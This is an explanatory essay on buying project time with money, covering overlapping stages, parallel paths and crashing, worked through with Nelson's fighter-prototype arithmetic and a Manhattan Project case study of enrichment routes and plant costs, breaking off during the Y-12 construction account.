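# Buying time with money: running development stages in parallel, at risk

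## How money can buy time, and the arithmetic of the bet

Most large projects are done in stages, and each stage normally starts only after the one before it is finished. The owner can often get the result sooner by spending more, which economists and project planners call the time-cost trade-off. Part of the extra money is spent at risk, meaning that the owner commits it before knowing whether what it buys will work or be needed. It may go on a factory for a product that fails its tests, or on a second design that nobody needs because the first one worked. The United States spent money this way on the atomic bomb, many other weapons and Covid-19 vaccines, and companies that build data centres for artificial intelligence do so today.

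Suppose a firm wants to sell a new kind of battery. Its chemists need twelve months to find a suitable material. Its engineers then test sample cells for six months, and if the cells pass, builders spend eighteen months putting up a plant. Done in that order, the project takes 36 months, and the firm never pays for a stage until the previous one has succeeded. It wastes very little money, but its builders do nothing for the first year and a half.

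### Three ways to shorten the work

The firm could overlap stages, which weapons buyers call concurrency, by starting to build the plant while the tests are still running. If construction and testing begin on the same day, the project takes 30 months, but a failed test leaves the firm with a third of a plant and no product to make there. The chemists could also study several materials at the same time, hoping that one works early. These are parallel paths, where the firm needs only one success and discards the rest. Or the firm could "crash" a single stage, as planners call it, by adding people or equipment, for instance with a night shift at the building site.

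Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer described all three methods in 1962 in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, a study of how the US military developed its arms. They had picked up the underlying idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories, as Scherer recalled in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Their time-cost curve plots a project's cost against its likely duration. Cutting the first months from the cheapest schedule costs little, but each further month costs more than the last. Schedules longer than the cheapest one also cost more, because overheads accumulate. Peck and Scherer advised buying months until the next one costs more than it is worth. A month's value may consist of money, lives or military advantage, and the higher it is, the more months an owner should pay to save.

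General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, denied that there was any trade-off between time and cost. The curve is also hard to check, because nobody runs the same development project at two speeds under controlled conditions, as Scherer conceded in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966). Much of the case for the curve's shape therefore rests on models.

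There are at least some figures from practice for crashing. Kelley and Walker's *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) describes a method they developed for the chemical company DuPont. Each job in a project has a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, which is the fastest it can be done. Some of the limits on speed are physical. A manager may have ten men for a job that has room for only five, and a crew starts to lose time to congestion well before the space is full.

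Kelley and Walker's team tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which they broke into 393 jobs. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and cutting another two months would have added only 1 per cent to the direct cost. Time could be saved so cheaply because only about a tenth of the jobs lay on the critical path, the longest chain of jobs that must follow one another, and speeding up any other job would not shorten the project. DuPont did not run the project on this schedule, so the savings were only calculated, and Kelley and Walker acknowledged that the first two months might reflect padding in the original estimate. But planners at DuPont's Louisville works used the method for maintenance shutdowns, and the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mostly because of better analysis. They expected to bring it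 down to 78 hours by speeding up the critical jobs as well.

As planners shorten the critical path, other chains of jobs become just as long, so saving each further day means speeding up more jobs at once. Eventually every job on one of these chains is at its crash duration, and the schedule cannot shrink further. This limit is the serial floor, the shortest time a project can take however much its owner spends. It exists because some steps must wait for others. For example, carpenters have to build the forms before anyone can pour the concrete. A different technique, such as paying for quick-setting concrete, can sometimes lower the floor, but an owner cannot count on finding one.

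### When an overlap pays

Starting a later stage early is a bet on the result of the earlier one. Let *p* be the probability that the early stage succeeds, *D* the number of months that the overlap saves, and *v* the value of a month. If the early stage fails, the owner loses *L*, the part of the early spending that nobody can recover. If it succeeds, there may still be a bill *R* for rework, which means changing or rebuilding what the builders made too early, once later findings show that it was wrong. On average the overlap pays when

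p·v·D > (1 − p)·L + p·R

Suppose the battery firm starts its plant three months before the test results are due. Suppose also that the cells have a one-in-five chance of passing, that success would require no rework, and that failure would lose the firm $500 million. If each month gained is worth *v*, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 × *v*, or 0.6*v*, and the expected loss is 0.8 × $500 million, or $400 million. The bet breaks even when *v* is about $667 million, which is more than a month is worth for most batteries.

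The answer depends heavily on the odds. With an even chance of success the break-even value falls to $167 million a month, and with nine chances in ten it falls to less than $19 million. It also follows that an overlap which will probably fail can be a perfectly good bet. At one chance in five the owner expects to lose the $500 million four times out of five, and should start early anyway if a month is worth a billion dollars. (This assumes an owner who can survive the loss. A small firm that would go bankrupt should want better terms.)

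Rework matters most where success is likely. When the chance of success is nine in ten, a rework bill of $150 million raises the break-even value from under $19 million a month to about $69 million, and most of the expected cost of haste then comes from projects that succeed. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) shows how large such bills can get in ambitious projects. Burton Klein, of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, compared the original designs of six fighter aircraft with the finished aircraft. Four ended up with a different engine, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three became essentially different aeroplanes. A manufacturer who had tooled up a factory from the first drawings would have had to redo much of that work.

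Klein found the same thing in airborne radar. In ten of the dozen programmes he examined, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test of a supposedly complete set as they had spent before it. He acknowledged that his evidence came from case studies, not a statistical survey, and most of the cases were military projects, which typically aimed at large advances. He contrasted these projects with bridges, whose designs seldom change much during construction. Even if a month is worth the same to the owners of a bridge and a fighter programme, only the bridge's owner can order the steel early with much confidence.

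Rework takes time as well as money, so *D* should count only the months still saved after the rework is done. An overlap that appears to save six months may save only two. *L* and *R* also depend on how people manage the overlap. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, which works through cases from electronic pagers and car doors, warns against the common advice to overlap as much as possible, because without careful management overlapping can increase effort and cost and make the product worse.

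### Several paths at once

Parallel paths deal with a different problem, which is that nobody knows which solution will work. If each of *n* paths has the same probability *p* of success, and their fates are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In an example from Scherer's 1966 paper, ten approaches with a 20 per cent chance each give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Each approach adds less than the one before, from 20 percentage points for the first to 16 for the second and fewer than three for the tenth. An owner should therefore add another approach only if the extra chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of that approach.

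That settles how many approaches to plan, but not when to run them. If all ten start together the owner pays for all ten. If they run one after another, an early success makes the rest unnecessary. Under Scherer's simplest assumptions, where every approach costs the same and takes one period, the same ten approaches give these averages:

| Schedule | Approaches paid for, on average | Periods until success or giving up, on average |
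|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Two rounds of five | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Five rounds of two | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Running approaches two at a time instead of one at a time saves two periods and adds the cost of half an approach, while running them all in one round instead of two saves only a third of a period and adds the cost of more than three approaches. This is Peck and Scherer's curve again, but here uncertainty alone produces it, without any crowding on building sites. Scherer proved that the curve has this shape whenever the approaches are equally promising and the owner spreads them evenly over time. He also found that haste costs more for owners who insist on near-certainty. With enough approaches for a 99 per cent chance of success, running everything in one period costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods, compared with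 1.4 times for a 50 per cent chance.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue in real projects. Suppose ten battery materials each have a 20 per cent chance of working, but all need the same electrolyte, which has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, each material independently has a 40 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or just under 50 per cent, far below the 89 per cent that the formula gives. Testing a hundred materials would hardly improve the odds, since they all fail if the electrolyte is unsafe.

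There are reasons to expect paths to overlap in this way. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) started from the premise that society uses only the best result of a race, so a near-copy of the winning project adds almost nothing. They agreed that "parallelism need not imply waste", but argued that competing teams, each wanting to win, choose projects that are too much alike. Putting all the teams in one organisation may not help. Scherer observed that when a single organisation runs several approaches, they tend to follow the line its senior experts favour. He called the Air Force's early devotion to heat-sink re-entry (protecting a warhead with a mass of heat-absorbing material) a glaring example. An owner who pays for ten paths should therefore check how many ways all ten could fail together.

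Dependence can also help the owner. If exactly one of five candidates is right and each is equally likely, trying all five guarantees success, whereas the formula for independent paths would give a 67 per cent chance. Dasgupta and Maskin thought some basic research was like this.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The best-known worked example of parallel paths comes from Richard Nelson, an economist at RAND. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended the strategy to the Air Force most clearly for cases where it sought a large technical advance, nobody could tell which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. The atomic bomb project, which pursued several routes to bomb material, is perhaps the most famous such case. Nelson's own illustration, published in a 1961 journal article, was an imaginary fighter aircraft.

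Building and flying one prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design (probability 0.4) needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. A poor design (probability 0.6) can also become a working fighter, but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes only one design, and picks a good one if it has one.

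With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The extra aircraft costs $10 million, but it cuts the risk of having to complete a poor design from 60 per cent to 36 per cent, which saves $12 million on average.

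The bargain ends there. Further prototypes still save time, but each adds more to the bill than it saves:

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
| 5 | $103.9m | 42.3 | $146.2m |

If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best, as Nelson concluded. The third prototype costs about $650,000 for each month it saves and the fourth about $2.2 million, so three is still best if a month of delay costs anything between those two amounts.

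With *n* prototypes, the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6^n months. More prototypes shrink the second term, which is the delay from bad luck, but they can't bring the project below 40 months. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months, completing a good design takes another 20, and the two steps must happen in sequence. Ten prototypes would cost about $150 million, and the project would still take slightly more than 40 months on average.

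To cut development time further, the Air Force would have to use another method. It could crash the stages, which means spending more to finish each one sooner. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends that a developer in a hurry spend faster on each project as well as run more of them. The Air Force could also overlap the stages by starting full development before the flight tests were over, and accept the risk of rework. Economists and engineers mostly studied these methods separately. *Concurrent Crashing and Overlapping in Product Development* (Roemer and Ahmadi, 2004) was the first paper in the product-development literature to combine the two in a formal model.

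Nelson's comparison also left out the option of shelving a disappointing prototype and trying another. In his example the Air Force builds all its prototypes at the same time, and if they are all poor it completes a poor one. Scherer pointed this out in a footnote in 1966 and worked through the consequences more fully in 2011. Suppose the Air Force builds one prototype, completes it if it is good, and otherwise drops it and builds the next, up to three. It spends $19.6 million on prototypes on average. Completing a good design adds $39.2 million to the expected cost, and the chance of ending up with a poor one adds $21.6 million. The total is $80.4 million, less than for any number of prototypes built at the same time, but the project takes 65.7 months.

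So the second prototype seemed to bring a free gain only because it was compared with a wasteful alternative. If the Air Force can try designs in sequence, it has to pay more to finish sooner. With each month of delay valued at $1 million, building three prototypes at once still costs less than building three in sequence, $137.3 million against $146.1 million. Building them in sequence becomes cheaper when a month is worth less than about $540,000.

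The two approaches also combine well. Suppose the Air Force builds three prototypes at once and, if all three are poor, builds three more before settling for a poor design. On Nelson's figures, this costs $88.8 million and takes 45.7 months. It is slightly cheaper and slightly faster than stopping at three, because the second round usually produces a good design, and starting again takes less time on average than completing a poor one.

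### The size of the prize and the value of a failure

Nelson assigned a fixed cost to each month of delay. Scherer instead treated a finished project as the start of a stream of benefits, so a late finish meant losing the earliest ones. In his calculations, larger annual benefits always justified trying more approaches per period, and therefore an earlier expected finish. A lower chance of success for each approach also justified trying more of them, provided the prize was large enough to make the attempt worthwhile. When each trial cost $1,000 and had a 1 per cent chance of success, no schedule was profitable until success was worth roughly $10,000 a year.

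At $25,000 a year, the best plan that ran every trial in the first year had 108 trials and a 66 per cent chance of success. With two rounds, it was worth planning for up to 174 trials, which raised the chance of success to 83 per cent and the expected time from one year to 1.42 years. The two-round plan was substantially more profitable. Third and fourth rounds added little, which suggests that an owner who can wait for one set of results gets most of the benefit of running trials in sequence.

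The arithmetic so far leaves out learning. If a failed attempt shows researchers how to do better next time, starting every attempt at once gives up that benefit, which strengthens the case for working in sequence. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, weigh the loss of learning against the cost of waiting. They find that it is better to test in sequence when tests are expensive, in parallel when tests are slow, and in batches in between. Drug companies used to make and test perhaps five or ten compounds per round, but moved to hundreds or thousands when new laboratory methods made each test far cheaper.

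Teams that work side by side can also learn from each other, and Scherer accepted that this might sometimes make parallel work cheaper as well as faster. He guessed that lessons carried from one round to the next were probably worth more, but admitted there was little evidence either way. The case for parallel work is stronger when a second success is still useful. Different customers may want different products. Payoffs from innovation are also very uneven, so an owner who stops at the first design that works may miss a much better one. In the studies Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 per cent of all the profits.

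All these calculations need probabilities that nobody knows at the start. This was less of a problem in Scherer's simulations, where the number of approaches in the early periods affected the result far more than the plan for later periods, which might never happen. He suggested that a manager should choose as well as possible for the current year and recalculate the schedule the next year, when the first results are in.

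## The Manhattan Project: several routes to bomb material at once

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, between 1942 and 1945. Its leaders knew several ways of making the explosive material for a bomb, but nobody could reliably estimate the odds that any of them would work. They also feared that Germany was ahead and that a few months might decide the war, so they pursued several methods at once, on an industrial scale. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculated that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants for producing bomb material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

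### The routes

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, a lighter form (or isotope) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes have the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical reactions cannot separate them, and their masses differ by only about 1 per cent.

Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the government's official account in 1945, explained why uranium isotopes are hard to separate in a chapter the Nuclear Weapon Archive has put online as *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*. In uranium hexafluoride, the only obviously suitable gas, the lighter molecules move slightly faster on average. When some of the gas seeps through a porous barrier, the first part through is richer in uranium-235, but the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 rises by a factor of only 1.0043. That ratio is 1 to 140 in natural uranium and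 9 to 1 in uranium of 90 per cent purity, so it must rise by a factor of about 1,260. Each pass multiplies the ratio, so this takes about 1,660 passes even if every one works perfectly.

Gaseous diffusion is this process on a huge scale. Pumps drive the gas through a long chain of barriers, called a cascade, and send the poorer part back to earlier stages. The theory was sound, but nobody knew how to make the barrier. Engineers needed a corrosion-resistant membrane with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010).

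The electromagnetic method gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. A single pass separates them almost completely, but the quantities are tiny. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, spent the next few years building much larger machines, which he called calutrons.

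A centrifuge spins the gas in a tall cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and operators draw off the lighter ones near the axis. Each machine separates them better than a diffusion barrier, but a useful plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines, all spinning at very high speed without breaking.

Philip Abelson, a physicist working mostly for the Navy, developed a fourth method, liquid thermal diffusion. He put liquid uranium hexafluoride between two upright pipes, one inside the other, and heated the inner pipe with steam while water cooled the outer one. The lighter isotope drifts towards the hot wall, and convection carries it to the top. The equipment was little more than plumbing, but Smyth thought a proper theory of thermal diffusion in liquids was practically impossible.

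Plutonium, a new element that the chemist Glenn Seaborg identified in February 1941, offered an alternative to all four. In a nuclear reactor, then called a pile, neutrons turn some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. By May Seaborg had shown that plutonium was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. This route avoided isotope separation, but no one had yet operated a reactor, and the extraction plant would have to scale up Seaborg's laboratory chemistry about a billionfold.

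### Betting on the slower horse

The first serious plan for a bomb relied on a single route. In July 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, recommended gaseous diffusion on a massive scale and dismissed plutonium and the other separation methods. The Americans accepted the committee's view that a bomb was feasible, but they continued work on the other methods.

James Conant, the president of Harvard, was the main scientific adviser to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research agency. Conant compared the methods to horses in a race. He counted five, because he listed reactors that used graphite to slow their neutrons separately from those that used heavy water. On 20 February 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, he advised Bush to push all five until 1 July, when he hoped a front runner would emerge. Even if all five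 had to continue until the end of the year, he expected the research to cost only $10 million to $17 million.

No front runner emerged, and the next stage, building pilot plants, would be much more expensive. In a letter to Bush that spring, quoted in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Conant explained why he still wanted to keep all five methods. They looked equally promising, he wrote, but unforeseen delays might make one finish six months or a year after another, so anyone who dropped two or three of them now "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

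Unlike the usual argument for parallel paths, Conant's holds even if every route works. Suppose that each of five routes is equally likely to finish at any point in a twelve-month window, and that their timings are independent. On average, a single route finishes six months into the window, the first of two finishes after four months, and the first of five after two. Backing all five instead of one therefore saves four months on average, and adding the second route provides half of that saving.

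On 23 May 1942 Conant met the heads of the research programmes. They estimated that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, though even the first took a year longer, but they could not agree on a method. Conant's biographer, James Hershberg, describes two unattractive options in *Conant & the Bomb*. They could pursue a "Napoleonic" programme on every front for hundreds of millions of dollars, or bet on one method that might produce no bomb. The group recommended taking all four methods then under consideration (the two kinds of reactor were now counted as one) to pilot plants and full production planning. Conant later played down his part, telling an interviewer "I didn't recommend anything", according to a transcript held at the Nuclear Museum.

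Good technical news made Conant more anxious to hurry. If several methods were likely to work, he argued, the Germans would probably succeed with one of them too, and they might be as much as a year ahead. If a dozen bombs could decide the war, "three months' delay might be fatal". There was much less reason to commit so much if the military thought that bombs would merely supplement other weapons. Conant also worried that scientists whose projects he cancelled might complain publicly about secret work. President Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June and asked only whether Bush had the money.

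General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took command in September, shared Conant's view. If one method was good and another promising, he said, the project should build both, because time was more important than money. But he also wanted decisions by the end of the year. Westinghouse's model centrifuge vibrated so badly in trials that its parts kept failing. Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in late October, and on 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves, cancelled it. Its supporters kept trying to revive it, and they had some grounds. Smyth reported that a pilot plant ran and separated uranium about as well as theory predicted, but there was no prospect of a reliable production plant soon.

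Expert opinion on the remaining methods changed within weeks. That autumn the committee of scientists in charge of research considered relying entirely on Lawrence's calutrons, but Conant talked them out of it. A review under Warren Lewis, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant objected that calutrons might yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944, whereas a diffusion plant would yield nothing until all of it was running. The managers of DuPont, the chemical company that Groves wanted for the plutonium work, saw little chance of mass-producing plutonium even by 1945. Such disagreement among well-informed people is good evidence for Conant's position, since a committee that had to choose one method might have chosen differently in October and in December.

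On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, an electromagnetic plant of a compromise size, and heavy-water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the reactors. The project skipped most of the pilot plants to save more time.

### The bill

In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost between $50 million and $100 million. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, later compiled what the project had spent by the end of 1945, and Wellerstein added a division between plant and operations:

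| | Plant | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | $458m | $54m | $512m |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | $301m | $177m | $478m |
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | $11m | $5m | $16m |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $340m | $50m | $390m |
| Heavy-water plants | $16m | $11m | $27m |
| Whole project | $1,382m | $508m | $1,890m |

K-25 and Y-12 each cost about five times the upper estimate for isotope separation, and the three uranium plants together cost just over $1 billion. One reason is that estimates of how much material a bomb would need rose. Theorists at Berkeley doubled their estimate in 1942, and in July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimates had indicated. Pursuing several routes gave no protection against this setback because it affected all of them at once. Groves responded by doubling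 the size of Y-12.

The people who chose to pursue every method did not know its real price. Bush's report of December 1942 itemised about $500 million for the entire project, roughly a quarter of what it eventually cost. They might have paid the full amount anyway. The war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 prices, according to Brookings, or nearly $70 billion a month over 1942–45. At the same prices the whole bomb project cost $21.6 billion, which is less than ten days of the war. Any route that brought peace a fortnight sooner would have paid for all of them in money alone. (Whether the bomb did shorten the war is a separate dispute.)

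### From rivals to a chain

The original plan was for K-25 to produce bomb-grade uranium by itself, in competition with Y-12, but both plants ran into serious trouble. At Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, magnet coils shorted and vacuum tanks leaked. The first four of its large oval calutron tracks first ran together in April 1944, four months late. K-25, a few miles away, still had no workable barrier.

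Groves had already begun to combine the two. In late summer 1943 he cut the most troublesome upper part from the K-25 cascade, so that the plant would enrich uranium to about 50 per cent and Y-12 would do the rest. K-25 still kept about two-thirds of the passes it would have needed to reach 90 per cent. In Smyth's terms, the ratio of U-235 to U-238 must rise by a factor of 140 to reach 50 per cent, but only by a further factor of nine to reach 90 per cent.

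Y-12 enriched uranium in two steps. By the end of February 1944 its Alpha machines had produced about 200 grams of uranium containing 12 per cent uranium-235, an enrichment factor of about 19. Smaller Beta machines then had to raise this to weapon grade, a further factor of 66 if the target was 90 per cent. But the barrier problem soon made even the new plan for K-25 look unrealistic. K-25's product would be so little enriched that it would have to go through the Alpha machines before the Beta machines could use it.

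Government scientists had passed over Abelson's thermal diffusion in 1940 and again in 1942, and a review in early 1943 supported more work on it, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion. They had judged it as a complete route to the bomb, and it was too slow for that. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out to Groves that it might help as a first step, by supplying Y-12 with slightly enriched uranium. Y-12's calutrons could each handle only so much uranium a day, so if the feed contained a fifth more uranium-235, they would collect roughly a fifth more.

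The new plant, S-50, could take its steam from the power station that the Army was building for K-25. Groves gave the contractor ninety days from 27 September to bring 2,142 columns into operation, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. S-50 was producing small amounts of material that winter, before it was complete. By March 1945 K-25 had proper barriers and was also working well. At first the engineers sent the output of both plants to Y-12. In February a production committee concluded that the best order would be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed this. S-50 slightly enriched uranium that started with 0.7 per cent uranium-235, K-25 raised the concentration further, and the Beta calutrons at Y-12 did the final enrichment.

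This order had a technical reason. A plant must handle at least 140 times as much uranium at the start of the process as at the end, so the early stages need a method that handles large volumes cheaply. Little material is left by the last stages, and the priorities there are machines that are convenient to run and don't hold uranium inside them for long. Smyth observed that the best method for one end may be wrong for the other.

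Lenfle, who studies project management, argues that the Manhattan Project reached a dead end because its leaders treated their options as competitors until mid-1944. Writers on parallel paths since Nelson had likewise assumed that the manager starts with a list of options, waits for information and picks the best. The project's leaders recovered by adding a method they had rejected, combining the separation processes, and moving staff at Los Alamos from one bomb design to another. In Lenfle's view, using thermal and gaseous diffusion to feed Y-12 "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb".

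He is right that the simple formula for parallel paths misses this benefit, because it counts a path as a success only if it reaches the goal unaided. By that standard, K-25 and S-50 were both failures in the summer of 1945, yet together with Y-12 they produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. His dating of the idea to combine the plants is less convincing. Groves had decided to use K-25 as a feeder for Y-12 almost a year before the crisis of 1944, so the managers thought of combining the methods before they had finished trying each one separately.

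Combining methods also depended on luck in the technology, as Lenfle recognises. The separation plants made the same product at different strengths, so one plant could further process another's output without much redesign. Uranium and plutonium could not be combined in this way, and the project had to carry both through to a finished weapon. It also helped that Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole programme and had the authority to rearrange it. Rival companies guarding their own methods would have found this much harder.

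### If they had chosen only one

Plutonium was the only route that demonstrably produced a bomb by August 1945 without help from the others. The reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, ran on natural uranium, so they needed nothing from the enrichment plants. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945 and larger quantities from May. The bomb tested in New Mexico on 16 July and the one dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August both used plutonium.

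Yet few people would have chosen plutonium in 1942. The British committee had dismissed it, DuPont's managers thought it unlikely to succeed, and Conant was particularly doubtful about a plan based on an element that nobody had yet made in visible quantities. The plan nearly failed in July 1944, when Los Alamos had to give up the simple gun design for plutonium. That left only implosion, which then seemed unlikely to work.

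If the committees had picked one method in 1942, they would probably have picked calutrons or gaseous diffusion, their two favourites. Gaseous diffusion alone would almost certainly not have produced enough uranium for a bomb by August 1945. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, was still being tested for leaks the winter before, and its design no longer included the upper stages needed for weapon-grade uranium. More money would not obviously have helped, because the delay came from developing the barrier, and Groves had already ordered a crash programme to do that.

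The case for relying on calutrons alone is harder to judge. Y-12 was making enriched uranium more than a year before K-25 worked properly, and by mid-1944 Lawrence was arguing that expanding Y-12 was the only way to get a bomb by 1945. The $512 million spent on K-25 could have bought him many more calutrons. But Y-12 was already short of skilled workers, electronic tubes and generators, which money could not quickly supply. Groves met his target of one uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 with all three plants contributing. Y-12 alone would probably have delivered that bomb some months late.

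Wellerstein relates that after the July test, Oppenheimer suggested recasting the uranium meant for Hiroshima into several implosion bombs, but Groves refused because he wanted the weapon out as fast as possible. If one gun bomb held enough uranium for several implosion bombs, Y-12 could perhaps have made enough for one implosion bomb by August even with a smaller output. But nobody could have planned on implosion in 1942.

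Thermal diffusion was at best a first step, and the centrifuge never reached production. If the project had chosen a single route in 1942, only plutonium would have been reasonably sure to meet the date, and choosing it would have looked reckless. Historians of the project tend to defend the decision to hedge. Lillian Hoddeson and her colleagues, whose history of Los Alamos Lenfle quotes, describe plutonium as a backup for uranium and the most costly example of multiple approaches. They think the uncertainties of the two materials justified pursuing both. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood but very hard to separate, while plutonium was easy to separate but almost unknown.

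Hanford, the backup, cost $390 million and supplied the material for two of the three bombs exploded in 1945. The three enrichment plants cost $1 billion, about as much as five days of the war, and supplied the material for one. Without those plants and the heavy-water programme, the project would have cost less than half as much and could still have produced a bomb by August. The extra billion is best understood as insurance, mainly against the failure of implosion, which was a serious possibility in the summer of 1944. At that time the uranium gun was the only weapon that Groves could promise with much confidence.

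### What was left after the war

The heavy-water plants were the project's cheapest insurance, at $27 million, or 1.4 per cent of total spending. They guarded against a failure of graphite in the reactors, which could have stopped the plutonium route. Graphite worked, so the project made little use of the heavy water, and this spending came closest to pure waste.

S-50 and Y-12 were useful only for a short time. S-50's thermal diffusion was too inefficient to continue in peacetime, and Y-12's calutrons were too expensive for regular weapons production, although the Nuclear Museum's *Isotope Separation Methods* (2014) credits the electromagnetic method with an important role in nuclear medicine. Some of Y-12's materials could be recovered, including almost 15,000 tons of silver that the Army had borrowed from the Treasury to wind the magnets because copper was scarce.

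K-25 and Hanford stayed in use longer. Gaseous diffusion, which handled only the middle stage of enrichment in 1945, remained important throughout the Cold War, and the United States went on making plutonium at Hanford for decades. Construction made up almost 90 per cent of the cost of each plant, a larger share than at the others, so much of the money bought lasting capacity. Later use was not a reason for building them in 1942, when the aim was a bomb in time for the war, but it means that less of the spending should be counted as a loss caused by haste.

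The centrifuge eventually became the standard way to enrich uranium, and it uses far less energy than gaseous diffusion. The Army stopped supporting it in January 1944, more than a year after the formal cancellation. In the early 1950s Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, prisoners of war in the Soviet Union, improved the American design by spinning the rotor on the tip of a needle, which removed most of the friction. Zippe later rebuilt the machine, largely from memory, at the University of Virginia, where the wartime project had begun. Conant may well have been right that the centrifuge was the weakest option for producing bomb material by 1945, since this improvement came several years after the war.

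## The Manhattan Project: building plants before the research was finished

Backing several routes protected the Manhattan Project against choosing the wrong one, but it didn't shorten the time needed to get from laboratory to factory. Engineers normally build a pilot plant first, a small working version in which they can find faults before paying for the full-sized one. On 12 November 1942 the Military Policy Committee decided to take gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the plutonium reactors straight to full scale. From then on, contractors poured concrete and ordered machinery while scientists were still working out what the machinery had to do.

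### Assuming success

General Groves wrote in his memoirs, quoted by Lenfle, that he decided almost at once to abandon normal procedure and build plants based on very little laboratory data. Plans always assumed success long before there were real grounds for it, because he saw no other way to compress the schedule. The schedule did not allow "the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step before proceeding with the next". He also thought delay did more harm than error. On 5 October 1942 he gave the physicists in Chicago a week to settle on a reactor design and, according to Gosling, told them that even a wrong decision was better than none.

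On the same visit, Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. As an engineer, he expected an answer like 25 or 50 per cent, but they said their figure was good to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the right amount might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 pounds. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He pressed them, concluded that nobody could do better yet, and went ahead.

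Even if a process worked, builders could not be sure how large a plant they needed. A plant sized for the middle estimate could work perfectly and still need ten times as long as planned to make one bomb. In July 1944, when the first reactor at Hanford was almost complete, planners could say only that three reactors would probably be enough.

Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. DuPont's engineers at first wanted to cool the production reactors with helium and ranked water fourth among the coolants. Fermi's calculations then showed that a reactor would have more spare neutrons than expected, which made water feasible, and DuPont switched in February 1943. Nobody had yet broken ground at Hanford, so correcting the mistake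 cost little. This supports Groves's view of wrong decisions, at least for those corrected before construction begins.

DuPont also insisted on an exception to the rule against pilot plants. It built a small reactor and chemical plant, called X-10, at Oak Ridge, although Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago research, saw no need for a reactor there. X-10 started up on 4 November 1943. It was cooled by air, so it was a poor model for Hanford's water-cooled reactors, but the chemists learned from it that bismuth phosphate, the compound they had chosen for extracting plutonium, did not work in the later step that concentrates the plutonium. Hanford's builders changed that step to use lanthanum fluoride. Engineers at the uranium plants had to discover such problems in the full-sized factories.

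### Rust in the magnets

Workers broke ground at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, on 18 February 1943, a month before the designers settled the plans. Groves demanded the first racetrack, an oval of 96 calutrons with their magnets, by 1 July, but the date slipped to 1 November.

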